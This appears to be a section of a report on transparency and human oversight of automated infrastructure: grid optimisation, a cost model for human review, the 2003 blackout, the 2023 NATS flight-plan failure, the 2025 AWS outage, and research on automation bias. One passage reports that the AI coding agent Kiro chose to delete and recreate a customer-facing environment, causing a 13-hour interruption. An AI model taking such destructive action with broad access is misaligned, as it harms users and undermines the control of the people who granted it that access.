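The simulation's reliability depends on its forecast. The researchers made switching plans and then changed the wind output, for instance by raising it 25% in the east of the grid and lowering it 25% in the west. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made it much worse and led to potentially disastrous overloads. Operators would want to identify those actions, and they could do so by running more simulations, without examining the neural network's internal workings.

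Fast computers also make it possible to search without machine learning. NESO examined the tools of six vendors, and the fastest by a significant margin used graphics processors to run simple DC calculations for a huge number of options at once. This method is easy to explain because it tries the options and keeps the best. The DC calculations ignore voltage problems, so someone still has to check the result with the AC equations.

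Operators forgo some savings to meet requirements that the software does not model. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 constraints on topological actions in Germany, only four of which an optimiser can directly include. The optimiser cannot directly account for short-circuit currents, wear on switches, staff availability or the procedures for restoring the grid after a blackout. German operators meet most such requirements by staying close to a default arrangement that has worked for years. An optimiser that departs from this arrangement may reduce calculated costs but leave engineers to check the remaining requirements.

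In a simulated 12-hour period, switching allowed the optimiser to cut a combined measure of cost and lost renewable energy by 47.3%. The plan required 76 switching actions, which Gardner and colleagues did not expect operators to accept. Much of the switching came from alternating between two grid arrangements in the last seven hours. When the researchers kept either arrangement for that whole period, the combined measure rose by no more than 0.5%. As with Rudin's models, several plans were almost equally good, so a person could choose the one that was easier to check and carry out. This was one winter morning on a test grid, and other periods may offer less choice. (Safety margins such as the N-1 rule also leave capacity unused, but companies need some margin for faults even if everyone understands the software.)

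### What interpretable systems cost to build

Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more work. Developers have to find out from people who know the field which kind of model they could follow, and then search for an accurate model of that kind. One version of the search looks for the set of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the exact minimum can be very hard, because the number of possible rule sets is enormous. Better algorithms have reduced this problem, and Rudin and colleagues found their seven-leaf tree for loan defaults in 8.1 seconds. Staffing may be a harder problem, since many organisations have no analysts who can build such models. The first version is also usually revised, because users can see its flaws and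 ask for changes. This adds to the cost, but the flaws of a black box would have gone uncorrected.

A more expensive model may not change the total cost of topology software very much. NESO estimates that fully automated software would cost £50–100 million over several years. It has little direct evidence on cost, but in similar grid-management systems, about 70% of the total cost of ownership went on the labour of putting them into service. Topology software may follow the same pattern.

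An opaque system can also cost more once it is in use. *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML* (Tirupati and Fu, 2025), a set of slides from ERCOT, lists interpretability and traceability among the requirements for ERCOT's applications. The reasons given include regulatory compliance, legal disputes and financial consequences. If a power plant's owner disputes a price, ERCOT has to show how its software calculated it. A few such disputes could easily cancel out the savings from developing an opaque system.

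Rudin suggests that organisations that introduce a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. An infrastructure company could voluntarily make the same comparison before it buys a system, and would then know whether it faces a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### When does human review pay?

Review takes time, and sometimes that time is worth more than the errors it prevents. Suppose that software issues a recommendation and an operator can either check it or let it go ahead. Six quantities matter:

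- p is the chance that the recommendation is bad.
- d is the chance that review catches a bad recommendation.
- H is the harm that a bad recommendation causes.
- c is the cost of the review, including the delay.
- f is the share of good recommendations that the operator wrongly rejects.
- S is the saving lost each time this happens.

Without review, the average harm per recommendation is p·H. Review stops a share d of the bad ones and reduces the harm to p·(1−d)·H, so its benefit is the difference, p·d·H. The company pays c for every review, whatever the outcome. A recommendation is good with probability 1−p, and the operator rejects a share f of the good ones at a loss of S each, which adds an average of f·(1−p)·S. Review therefore pays if

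p·d·H > c + f·(1−p)·S.

Here is an example with illustrative numbers. One recommendation in 1,000 is bad (p = 0.001) and causes €2,000,000 of harm. Review costs €200 and catches 60% of the bad recommendations (d = 0.6). The operator also wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, at a loss of €5,000 each. The benefit of review is 0.001 × 0.6 × €2,000,000 = €1,200 per recommendation. The cost is €200 + 0.05 × 0.999 × €5,000, or about €450, so the company should review the recommendations.

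If the operator catches only 20% of the bad recommendations, the benefit falls to €400 while the cost stays at €450, so review loses money. Review breaks even at a detection rate of about 22%. More than half of the cost comes from good recommendations that the operator rejects, so a company that counts only staff time will underestimate the cost of review.

Transparency affects the formula mainly through d, f and c. A useful display helps the operator catch more bad recommendations, reject fewer good ones or decide faster. A long explanation that nobody has time to read only raises c. A company can't assume that explanations raise d without testing them in experiments with operators.

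Better software weakens the case for review. With the original 60% detection rate, review costs more than it saves once fewer than about one recommendation in 2,700 is bad. But a company can choose which recommendations to review. Suppose that a simple test, such as whether the grid is in a state that was rare in the software's training data, flags 10% of recommendations, and that these include 80% of the bad ones. Eight in 1,000 flagged recommendations are then bad, and reviewing one brings an average benefit of €9,600 at a cost of about €450. For the rest, the cost is the same but the benefit is only about €270. Over 10,000 recommendations, reviewing everything gains the company about €7.5 million, while reviewing only the flagged ones gains about €9.2 million. This advantage depends on the test finding the risky cases.

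### What the formula leaves out

An average can obscure rare catastrophes. An average harm, H, of about €2 million could come from 999 mishaps at €1 million each and one blackout at €1 billion. If one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, the blackout occurs about once in a million recommendations. A company with records of 50,000 recommendations would probably never have seen one and would estimate H at half its true value. It might also measure d on the ordinary mishaps, even though the blackout is the case the operator is least likely to recognise. A company also can't treat a loss that would bankrupt it as only a thousand times worse than one it could absorb.

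The formula also treats each recommendation as separate, but one faulty data feed could spoil hundreds in a row. An operator who catches the first can stop the rest, which makes review worth much more than the formula implies. Reviewers may also learn something that improves later decisions. Rudin's team in New York benefited most from finding out what was wrong with its data, a benefit that would not have been visible in any single prediction. Review may also help operators keep their skills, if they work through the problem rather than just press "confirm".

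The company keeps much of the saving S, while customers who lose power suffer much of the harm H. If the company counts only its own losses, it will therefore review too little. Customers and regulators may also want a named person to answer for certain decisions even when review costs more than it saves, because they value accountability, which the company's accounts leave out. But a person who can't understand a recommendation can take only nominal responsibility for it.

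Finally, some decisions, such as those made by protective relays, are too fast for anyone to review as they happen. Engineers have to review the rule beforehand, when they choose and test it, and examine the logs afterwards.

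## What has happened when operators could not see what their automation was doing?

Nobody can review an automated decision without seeing what the software has done, and in some large infrastructure failures the people in charge could not see it. This worsened the North American blackout of August 2003 and the British air traffic failure of August 2023, and it slowed recovery from the October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The programs involved in all three followed instructions that engineers had written, so none was a failure of machine learning.

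Three failures can show how a lack of information causes damage, but not how often it does, because investigators rarely publish long reports on faults that operators noticed in time.

### How a silent alarm failure contributed to a blackout

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario lost power. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion. These figures come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The blackout began in northern Ohio, where the company FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. MISO, the regional coordinator, was responsible for monitoring several companies' grids and warning them of danger.

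Operators can't watch every reading from a grid, so FirstEnergy's control system included a program that raised an alarm when, for example, a breaker opened or a voltage fell too low. Shortly after 14:14, this program got stuck on a single event, and new readings piled up until they overflowed its memory. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the bug was buried in four million lines of code.

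The rest of the control system kept collecting correct readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have found each failed line by paging through their screens, but they had no reason to look, because a quiet alarm system normally meant that nothing was wrong. A second alarm can be set up to sound when the alarm program itself fails, but FirstEnergy had none.

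FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarms had stopped or that servers had failed, and its IT staff knew only about the servers. At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and its programs moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still stuck after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff received an automatic message about each failure and restarted the main server at 15:08. Alarms were still not arriving, but diagnostics showed every program running, so the IT staff thought they had solved the problem and did not ask the operators about alarms.

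At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator gave a result with too large an error because its model of the grid still included a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the automatic five-minute runs while he looked for the fault. He fixed it by about 13:00, but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on and went to lunch.

Someone noticed the problem at about 14:40, but by then another line had failed in southern Ohio, and the estimator had no data link for that one either. The line failure hardly affected FirstEnergy's grid, but MISO's software could not reach a valid result until someone corrected the model, and a MISO operator at first said mistakenly that the line was in service. MISO's analysis worked again at 15:41 and ran automatically by 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

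| Time | What happened on the grid | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A 597-megawatt generating unit shut down | They worried about voltage and asked other plants for support |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touched a tree, disconnected and reconnected | They had no alarm; a neighbouring company, AEP, phoned at 14:32 |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line hit a tree and failed, at 44% of its rated load | Nothing |
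| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree and failed, at 88% of its rated load | They had no alarm, but power plants soon phoned about strange readings |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton failed for good after another tree contact, at 93% of its emergency rating | One operator told the IT staff at 15:42 that nothing was updating |
| 16:05 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnected | They knew the grid was in trouble but had not declared an emergency |

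The protective relay on the Sammis–Star line could not distinguish the very high current and low voltage from a short circuit, so it opened the line even though no tree had touched it. Lines and power plants then disconnected too quickly for people to intervene, and by 16:12 the grid had broken up into separate islands.

### Would working alarms have prevented it?

Just before 15:05, FirstEnergy's grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. After the Harding–Chamberlin line failed, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, which requires it to withstand the loss of any single component. Industry policy gave the company 30 minutes to correct this, but the next line, Hanna–Juniper, failed after 26. Even a well-informed control room might therefore not have prevented the second failure.

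The operators would still have had more than half an hour to prevent the regional blackout. Investigators calculated that disconnecting customers who were using 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed would have averted it. That was more than a fifth of the area's demand, but only about 2% of the demand eventually lost in the blackout. Moving generation between power plants would not have been enough.

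It is less certain that FirstEnergy could have disconnected so many customers in time. It could switch off few of them remotely and usually had to send staff out. Operators would have had an hour to arrange this if they had known about the first failure at 15:05, but only 20 minutes if they had not understood the situation until 15:45. Working alarms would probably have prevented the wider blackout, but only if the operators had recognised the danger and been willing to black out part of Cleveland. FirstEnergy did not routinely simulate the loss of further lines, so an alarm would have shown which line had failed but not how close the others were to overload.

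FirstEnergy's operators received correct information by telephone. When AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the 14:27 failure, a FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem. That reply led AEP to treat its own accurate recording as a "fluke". An operator at a nuclear plant also called three times about voltage swings. The FirstEnergy operators' behaviour resembles automation bias, except that they trusted the absence of an output.

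The control room's organisation made these clues harder to combine. Operators with different duties sat across a hall from one another, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely passed on what callers had told them. The control room had no wall map of the grid, which might have shown several lines out at once. FirstEnergy had also never used a simulator to train its operators for emergencies.

MISO's computers recorded the breakers opening on the Harding–Chamberlin line, but its operators did not learn that the line had failed until they read the log that evening. The display did not show which line the breakers belonged to, so operators had to look it up by hand.

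### Trees, voltage studies and responsibility

The first three lines failed when they touched trees that had grown too tall over several years, not because of the alarm failure. All three were carrying loads within their limits. With proper tree trimming, the alarm program could have been stuck all afternoon with little consequence. Consultants to the investigation found that FirstEnergy's trimming followed common industry practice, but concluded that the practice needed significant improvement.

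The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force listed the operators' poor awareness of the grid as one of four groups of causes. It also blamed FirstEnergy for failing to study how vulnerable the Cleveland area was to low voltage, and the regional coordinators for giving too little help.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the industry body that wrote the reliability standards, rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and traced the causes to decisions by people and organisations. This is the right way to assign responsibility, even for the software failure. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, though not in the same way, and the company had already decided to replace the control system. Until then, the company could have checked the alarms more carefully.

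MISO still considered its state estimator unfinished in August 2003 and completed it afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reported that the investigators made 46 recommendations, with replacing voluntary reliability rules with mandatory ones at the top of the list. The investigators also asked for better training and certification of operators (ACHR News, 2004).

A useful technical safeguard is to send a test alarm through the whole system every minute or so and alert someone if it does not reach the operator's screen. At 15:08, FirstEnergy's IT staff checked only whether the program was running, which did not help.

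### One flight plan stops two systems

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday and one of the busiest travel days of the year, Britain's automatic flight plan processing failed. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the country's aviation regulator, estimates that this affected over 700,000 people. Aviation News Online breaks this down into about 300,000 people with cancelled flights, 95,000 with delays of more than three hours and 300,000 with shorter delays. The CAA appointed an independent panel, which reconstructed the failure in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

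Before a flight, an airline files a plan that lists the waypoints, or named positions, along the route. Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, adds more waypoints and sends the plan to the countries concerned. In Britain, a program at the air traffic company NATS works out which part of the route lies in British airspace, so that controllers receive only the details they need.

That morning the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then searched for the exit point. A valid exit also had to appear in the airline's original plan. The program correctly rejected two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them. The next candidate was Deauville in France, code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long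 before it reached Britain.

According to this result, the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it. The program generated a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep false data from reaching controllers. The backup took over and received the same plan. It ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it reached the same result and disconnected too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

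Staff could still type in flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so at busy times. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, which became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route. NATS therefore restricted traffic from 11:00, first to 360 flights an hour and, by 13:00, to 30. It lifted the last restriction at 18:03. The panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure.

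### Why the diagnosis took four hours

Unlike the operators in Ohio, the engineers at NATS had an alarm and knew that both systems had stopped. They did not know that one flight plan had caused the failure, or that the plan was still waiting to be processed again.

A separate message switch passed plans to the processing program and deleted each one from its queue only after the program confirmed receipt. The program had disconnected before confirming the faulty plan, so whenever the engineers reconnected the two, the switch sent the same plan and the program shut down again. Both systems were working as designed. The engineers understood both systems well but knew less about the connection between them, which was poorly documented.

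They were also slow to call for help. An engineer on site began checks at once, but the more specialised engineer on call did not hear about the problem until 34 minutes later, according to Newswav. That engineer tried to fix it remotely, had trouble with password verification, and then needed an hour and a half to reach the site for a full restart. A restart could not solve the problem while the faulty plan remained at the front of the queue. Following protocol, the team waited more than three hours to ask for a design expert and more than four to call the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft.

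Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes. The engineers had to move one message from the queue that sent messages automatically to another that held them until someone released them.

Having this knowledge earlier would very probably have changed the outcome. NATS estimates that manual entry can keep the stored data accurate for about two hours before restrictions become necessary. If someone had called the manufacturer in the first few minutes, engineers might have had well over an hour of that time to test and apply the solution. NATS might still have needed some restrictions, but probably for less than seven hours.

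More staff would not necessarily have supplied the missing knowledge. On 28 August, an engineer on site would not have had to travel, but would still not have known about the queue. NATS calculated that keeping a specialised engineer on site at all times would take 102 more people and cost £11.5–16.9 million a year. The panel put the total cost of the failure at roughly £75–100 million, so the extra staff would have to prevent one such failure every four to nine years to cover their cost. A rule to call the manufacturer as soon as both systems fail would cost much less. The panel recommended matching on-site cover to demand, with more of it in the busy summer months.

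NATS first spoke to most airlines and airports directly at 11:45, more than three hours after the failure began, and some smaller ones heard about it from the media. Most airlines and airports told the panel that an earlier warning would have helped them prepare and reduced the effect on passengers. NATS worried that warnings about problems it might solve quickly could themselves cause disruption.

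### A requirement that everyone had written down

More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint, which the industry has long known. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicates. Frequentis Comsoft included the requirement in its design but left the necessary logic out of the code, and neither company's tests revealed the omission.

The testers had a written requirement about duplicate waypoints and could have tested it with an invented route, so they did not have to foresee this particular flight. Both companies argued that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, since the software had processed more than 15 million plans without the same problem. The panel had expected the testers to check the requirement and recommended a review of how NATS assures its software.

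NATS also defended the shutdown, arguing that stopping was safest because the program could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The panel replied that the system should have set the plan aside, for example by quarantining it. The panel has the better argument, at least about the backup. When two systems fail within seconds of receiving the same plan, that plan is the most likely cause, and staff who can enter 60 plans an hour by hand can handle one more. In discussion, Frequentis Comsoft agreed that, with hindsight, the design should have kept the plan away from the backup. Designing a fallback that does not share the main system's fault is a larger problem.

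After the failure, NATS put filters in the message switch to stop the same combination of waypoints from reaching the program. It also replaced its overloaded telephone conferences with a better system. The filters address this fault but not the general lack of knowledge about how the systems fit together. NATS's own investigation found that keeping an up-to-date map of all its systems was "effectively impossible" and listed this as a minor finding, but the panel called it a major one. NATS now plans to replace the software in 2030, by which time the staff who understand the old system best will have retired.

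The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, chose not to audit any upgrade of the program, largely because it expected a failure to have little effect on safety. It was right about safety, but it had not accounted for the passengers who would be stranded. The panel recommended that future decisions about audits also be based on how much airspace capacity would remain during a failure.

### When automated processes overwrite each other

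The AWS outage began at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted until 14:20 the next day. It affected one region, in northern Virginia, but many online services run there. The best account is AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which is detailed and frank about the software but does not give the number of customers affected. No outside body has investigated the outage as officials did in the other two cases.

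The fault was in the domain name system (DNS), which translates the name of an internet service into the numerical addresses of its computers. DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records. AWS updates them automatically as computers fail or new ones become available. A program called the Planner regularly issues a new plan for which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

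Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Planner has issued plan 100. The collision then happened in five steps:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use, begins to apply it and runs into unusual delays.
2. The Planner goes on to issue plans up to 120, and Enactor B quickly applies plan 120 to every record.
3. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 120.
4. A finally reaches the main record for DynamoDB and replaces plan 120 with plan 100. It checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result of that check is now out of date.
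5. B's clean-up deletes plan 100. Because this is now the active plan, every address in the record disappears.

Computers trying to open a new connection to the database by its usual name could no longer find it. Deleting the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a newer plan, so the automation could not repair the empty record and engineers had to correct it by hand.

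Engineers call such an error a race condition, since the result depends on which process acts first. Redundancy had failed to help in Ohio and Britain, but here it was part of the cause, because the error required more than one Enactor. An extra check of the plan's age at the moment of writing, or a rule against deleting the active plan, would probably have prevented the outage. Model checking has exposed other bugs in DynamoDB and might have found this one beforehand. AWS does not say whether anyone had used it on the Planner and Enactors.

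### Fifty minutes to diagnose, fourteen hours to recover

AWS's engineers found the cause by 00:38, after 50 minutes. By 01:15 they had made temporary repairs that reconnected some internal services and restored tools they needed for the rest of the work. They restored all the DNS information by 02:25. Faster diagnosis could therefore have saved at most 50 minutes of an outage that lasted more than 14 hours.

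Failures triggered by the first one took up most of the remaining time. The system that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB to renew a record, called a lease, for each server. While DynamoDB was unavailable, leases expired. When it returned, the system tried to renew so many at once that new leases expired before it could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. Engineers tried several remedies, and at 04:14 they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines. All the leases were back by 05:28.

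At this stage the engineers needed to know how their automation would behave when it restarted under an enormous backlog. They could have learned this only by testing or rehearsing a recovery beforehand, because even a complete display of the system's current status would not have shown it. A tested procedure might have saved much of the three hours between 02:25 and 05:28, and perhaps prevented some of the later delays.

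Another automated system then made matters worse by acting on misleading health checks. AWS uses these checks to test whether the servers behind its load balancers, which distribute traffic, are working. New servers failed the checks because their network settings had not yet arrived, so the software repeatedly removed healthy equipment from service and returned it when the next check succeeded. Monitoring detected the problem at 06:52. At 09:36 engineers turned off the automatic removals, and the connection errors stopped. They turned them back on at 14:09, shortly after new servers began starting normally again.

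Customers also had trouble getting information. They could not open or read support cases until 02:40. The support centre moved to another region, as AWS had designed it to do in such an event, but a faulty account system then blocked legitimate users.

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. It also promised to limit how much capacity the health checks could remove, control backlogs better, and test the recovery process for server leases. These changes address both the original bug and the slow recovery, but only another large disturbance or tests that AWS publishes will show whether they work.

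### Outages attributed to AI agents

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS had suffered two outages involving its own AI tools, according to Reuters. In one of them, in December 2025, engineers had allowed Kiro, an AI coding agent, to make certain changes to a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

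Amazon confirmed an interruption but disputed the explanation. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company blamed user error, in the form of a role with misconfigured access rights, and argued that any developer tool or manual change could have led to the same result. The Decoder reported that Amazon had told the Financial Times the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An AWS spokesperson added that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action (PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*).

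These accounts are compatible, since Kiro may have chosen a destructive action and excessive permissions may have let it proceed. Amazon's argument resembles NERC's refusal to blame the trees. People decided what access the agent had, so they are responsible for the result, but it still matters what the agent did with that access. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same mistake but pointed out that an AI agent made it in this case. Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't judge how much that means without published error rates for agents and people.

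The second incident is harder to assess. Amazon first said the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if something went wrong in an internal system or in another part of Amazon.

A log of the agent's actions could settle much of the dispute about Kiro. It would show what the engineer asked for, whether Kiro proposed the deletion and waited for approval, and what the engineer saw before approving it. AWS wrote an internal report but did not publish it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. AWS's public summaries of major outages include the one in October 2025 but nothing about Kiro, which is not surprising because the December interruption was much smaller. Outsiders are left with anonymous accounts and the company's denial.

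Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. This would help whether the main problem was the agent's judgement or the engineer's permissions, so the change is not evidence of which explanation Amazon's engineers found more convincing.

In a later Financial Times report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, several Amazon engineers said their units were handling more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts. If they are right, an increase in outages after a company introduces AI agents could be partly due to having fewer people to prevent or catch mistakes, whether people or AI make them.

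## How does reliance on automation change the people who supervise it?

Operators who supervise software can lose some of their ability to catch mistakes, because supervising exercises different skills from doing the work by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly with examples from industrial plants and cockpits. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. These tend to be the hard ones, and operators now have to do them without the practice they used to get from the easy ones.

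### How good automation weakens its own backup

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator makes 20 balancing decisions per shift and works 150 shifts a year, for a total of 3,000 decisions. If a program takes over 98% of them, she is left with 60 a year, or one every two or three shifts. Seeing the result of every decision used to teach her how quickly each plant responds or how far off the solar forecast tends to be on a foggy morning. The 60 decisions she still makes are the unusual ones, and she now makes them without the practice that kept her judgement sharp.

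An operator's skill at controlling equipment also fades. Experienced plant operators can bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshoot and correct. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. If she takes over and a reading looks strange, she can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or she misjudged her last adjustment.

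Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, because people remember little of what they have never applied. She also noted a concern that automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A company may therefore see no problem for years after it automates a task. Swissgrid's operators balanced the grid by hand until 2025, so a good record in the Autopilot's first few years will be weak evidence of how their successors would cope without it.

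Even a well-practised operator who has only been watching a process also lacks a current mental picture of it. People who control a process by hand form this picture mostly from their own predictions and decisions, such as that the plant is slow today or that a line will need attention at four o'clock. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who receives a proposal at 14:50 and has to decide by 14:55 does not have time to do so.

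People usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. The operator is then less skilled and busier, at a time when she needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload. Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. If a tank leaks slowly, an automatic controller can hold the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, then drops quickly.

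Automation does not always have this effect. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots reported planning less deeply with an autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. In the emergency, the autopilot presumably freed them to think about what to do next. Software that takes over routine work can therefore help people handle a fault elsewhere, as long as the software keeps working.

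### Why checking turns into pressing "Proceed"

People who check software's recommendations may become less careful when errors are rare. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is bad, and the operator from the earlier example now has to check 3,000 a year. At two minutes each, she spends 100 hours a year looking for about three errors. Almost every time, she would have got the same result by pressing "Proceed" without looking. Nothing in her daily experience rewards careful checking, which delays her other work when she is busy. After a few months, she may notice only that each recommendation looks like all the others.

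Automation bias can develop this way even in operators who are not lazy or unusually trusting of computers. An operator may carry out a bad recommendation, or may fail to act because the software did not warn her, as happened in Ohio in 2003 when the alarms stopped working.

Trying harder doesn't help operators much. Bainbridge cites experiments from as early as 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Companies sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

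Checking is even harder when the software is better at the task than the person. If a company introduces an optimiser because it can weigh hundreds of limits at once, an operator can't repeat the calculation in her head and can judge only whether the answer looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this task impossible, which is too strong for grid decisions that an operator can test in a simulator. But the test can't show whether a better action exists, and it won't help if the simulator uses the same faulty data as the optimiser.

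A company that estimates the value of human review should therefore be careful about where it gets its figures. In a trial where one recommendation in ten is bad, operators expect errors and might catch 60% of them. In service, where one in 1,000 is bad, the same operators might catch 20%, which was too few to justify review in the earlier example. People often miss the first failure of a reliable system and do better at later ones, so a trial with many failures will probably overstate the share of errors that operators catch in service.

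Excessive checking is also a problem. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made all the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. She also knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. They may have been protecting their skills, or relieving the boredom of a job that gave them a lot of responsibility and little to do.

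### What the experiments found

Many researchers expect more automation to improve results while it works and to make them worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe how they tested the idea in 2014 with a meta-analysis, a combined analysis of earlier studies, that covered 18 experiments. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

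Each experiment compared at least two versions of an automated system. The researchers ranked the versions by how much of the work the software did. Software that chooses an action ranks above software that only analyses information, and software that acts unless someone objects ranks above software that waits for approval. They then ranked the results, treating two versions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two such rankings agree. Without ties, it is

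τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Three versions give three pairs. If performance improves with every increase in automation, τ is 1. If two pairs follow that order and one reverses it, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If performance worsens with every increase, τ is −1.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ as automation increased |
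|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but results varied a lot between experiments. More automation reduced awareness in five experiments, made no difference in four and improved it in two. The awareness result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the workload result just missed it. The figures also don't measure the size of an effect. A τ of −0.34 means that performance after a breakdown tended to be worse with more automation, but the loss could be a few seconds' delay or a complete failure to cope.

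The most useful result for designers comes from six of the experiments, which compared software that only gathered or analysed information with software that also chose or carried out actions. In these, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown. Choosing an action seems to make people think about the state of the system, and they may stop doing so when software chooses for them. If so, a program in a grid control room that shows which line would overload after a fault would be much less risky for operators' skills than one that also picks the breaker to open.

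However, the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, since the others did not measure manual performance after a complete breakdown. Members of the team behind the meta-analysis also ran both of those experiments. The idea is plausible and the results support it, but two experiments are too few to establish a general rule for control rooms.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used people with expertise in the task. A student who has used a simulation for an hour hasn't built up years of manual skill that could fade, so the experiments can show what happens when someone has a poor picture of the current situation, but very little about how skill fades over years.

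### Why nuclear crews did not show the same pattern

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear control room, guided by a computerised tool with one manual version and three degrees of automation. The crews' awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled a failure.

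Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their best argument is that the simulated failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, whereas the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself stops or gives bad advice. The procedure tool seems to have kept working as intended. A tool that helps people deal with faults could easily improve their response to a broken valve and still leave them helpless when the tool itself fails.

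The same difference exists on the grid. If a line fails while a decision-support tool is working, the tool may help the operator find a remedy faster. If the tool freezes, or recommends opening the wrong breaker, the operator needs the knowledge that the tool may have let her forget. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is encouraging about the line failure but provides little evidence about the frozen tool. (Line failures are surely much more common, so their result is still important.)

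The other criticisms vary in strength. Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness by asking crews which plant readings were important. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that someone may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. This objection is fair and makes the reported rise in awareness hard to interpret. They also noted that the study had only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a moderate loss of performance. The small sample can explain why the study found no effects on workload or failures, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in awareness. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether a gain in normal operation came with a loss elsewhere.

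As automation increased, the crews reported more problems from being left out of the work, although their measured performance did not decline. Wickens and colleagues wanted to give these reports more weight. Experienced operators may well notice a risk that a few simulated scenarios don't reveal, but they may also simply dislike a tool that changes their job.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms and kept their sceptical conclusion. They argued in a related exchange that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers can't use experiments with simple tasks to predict how people will perform in a control room. If they are right, more student experiments would not resolve the disagreement.

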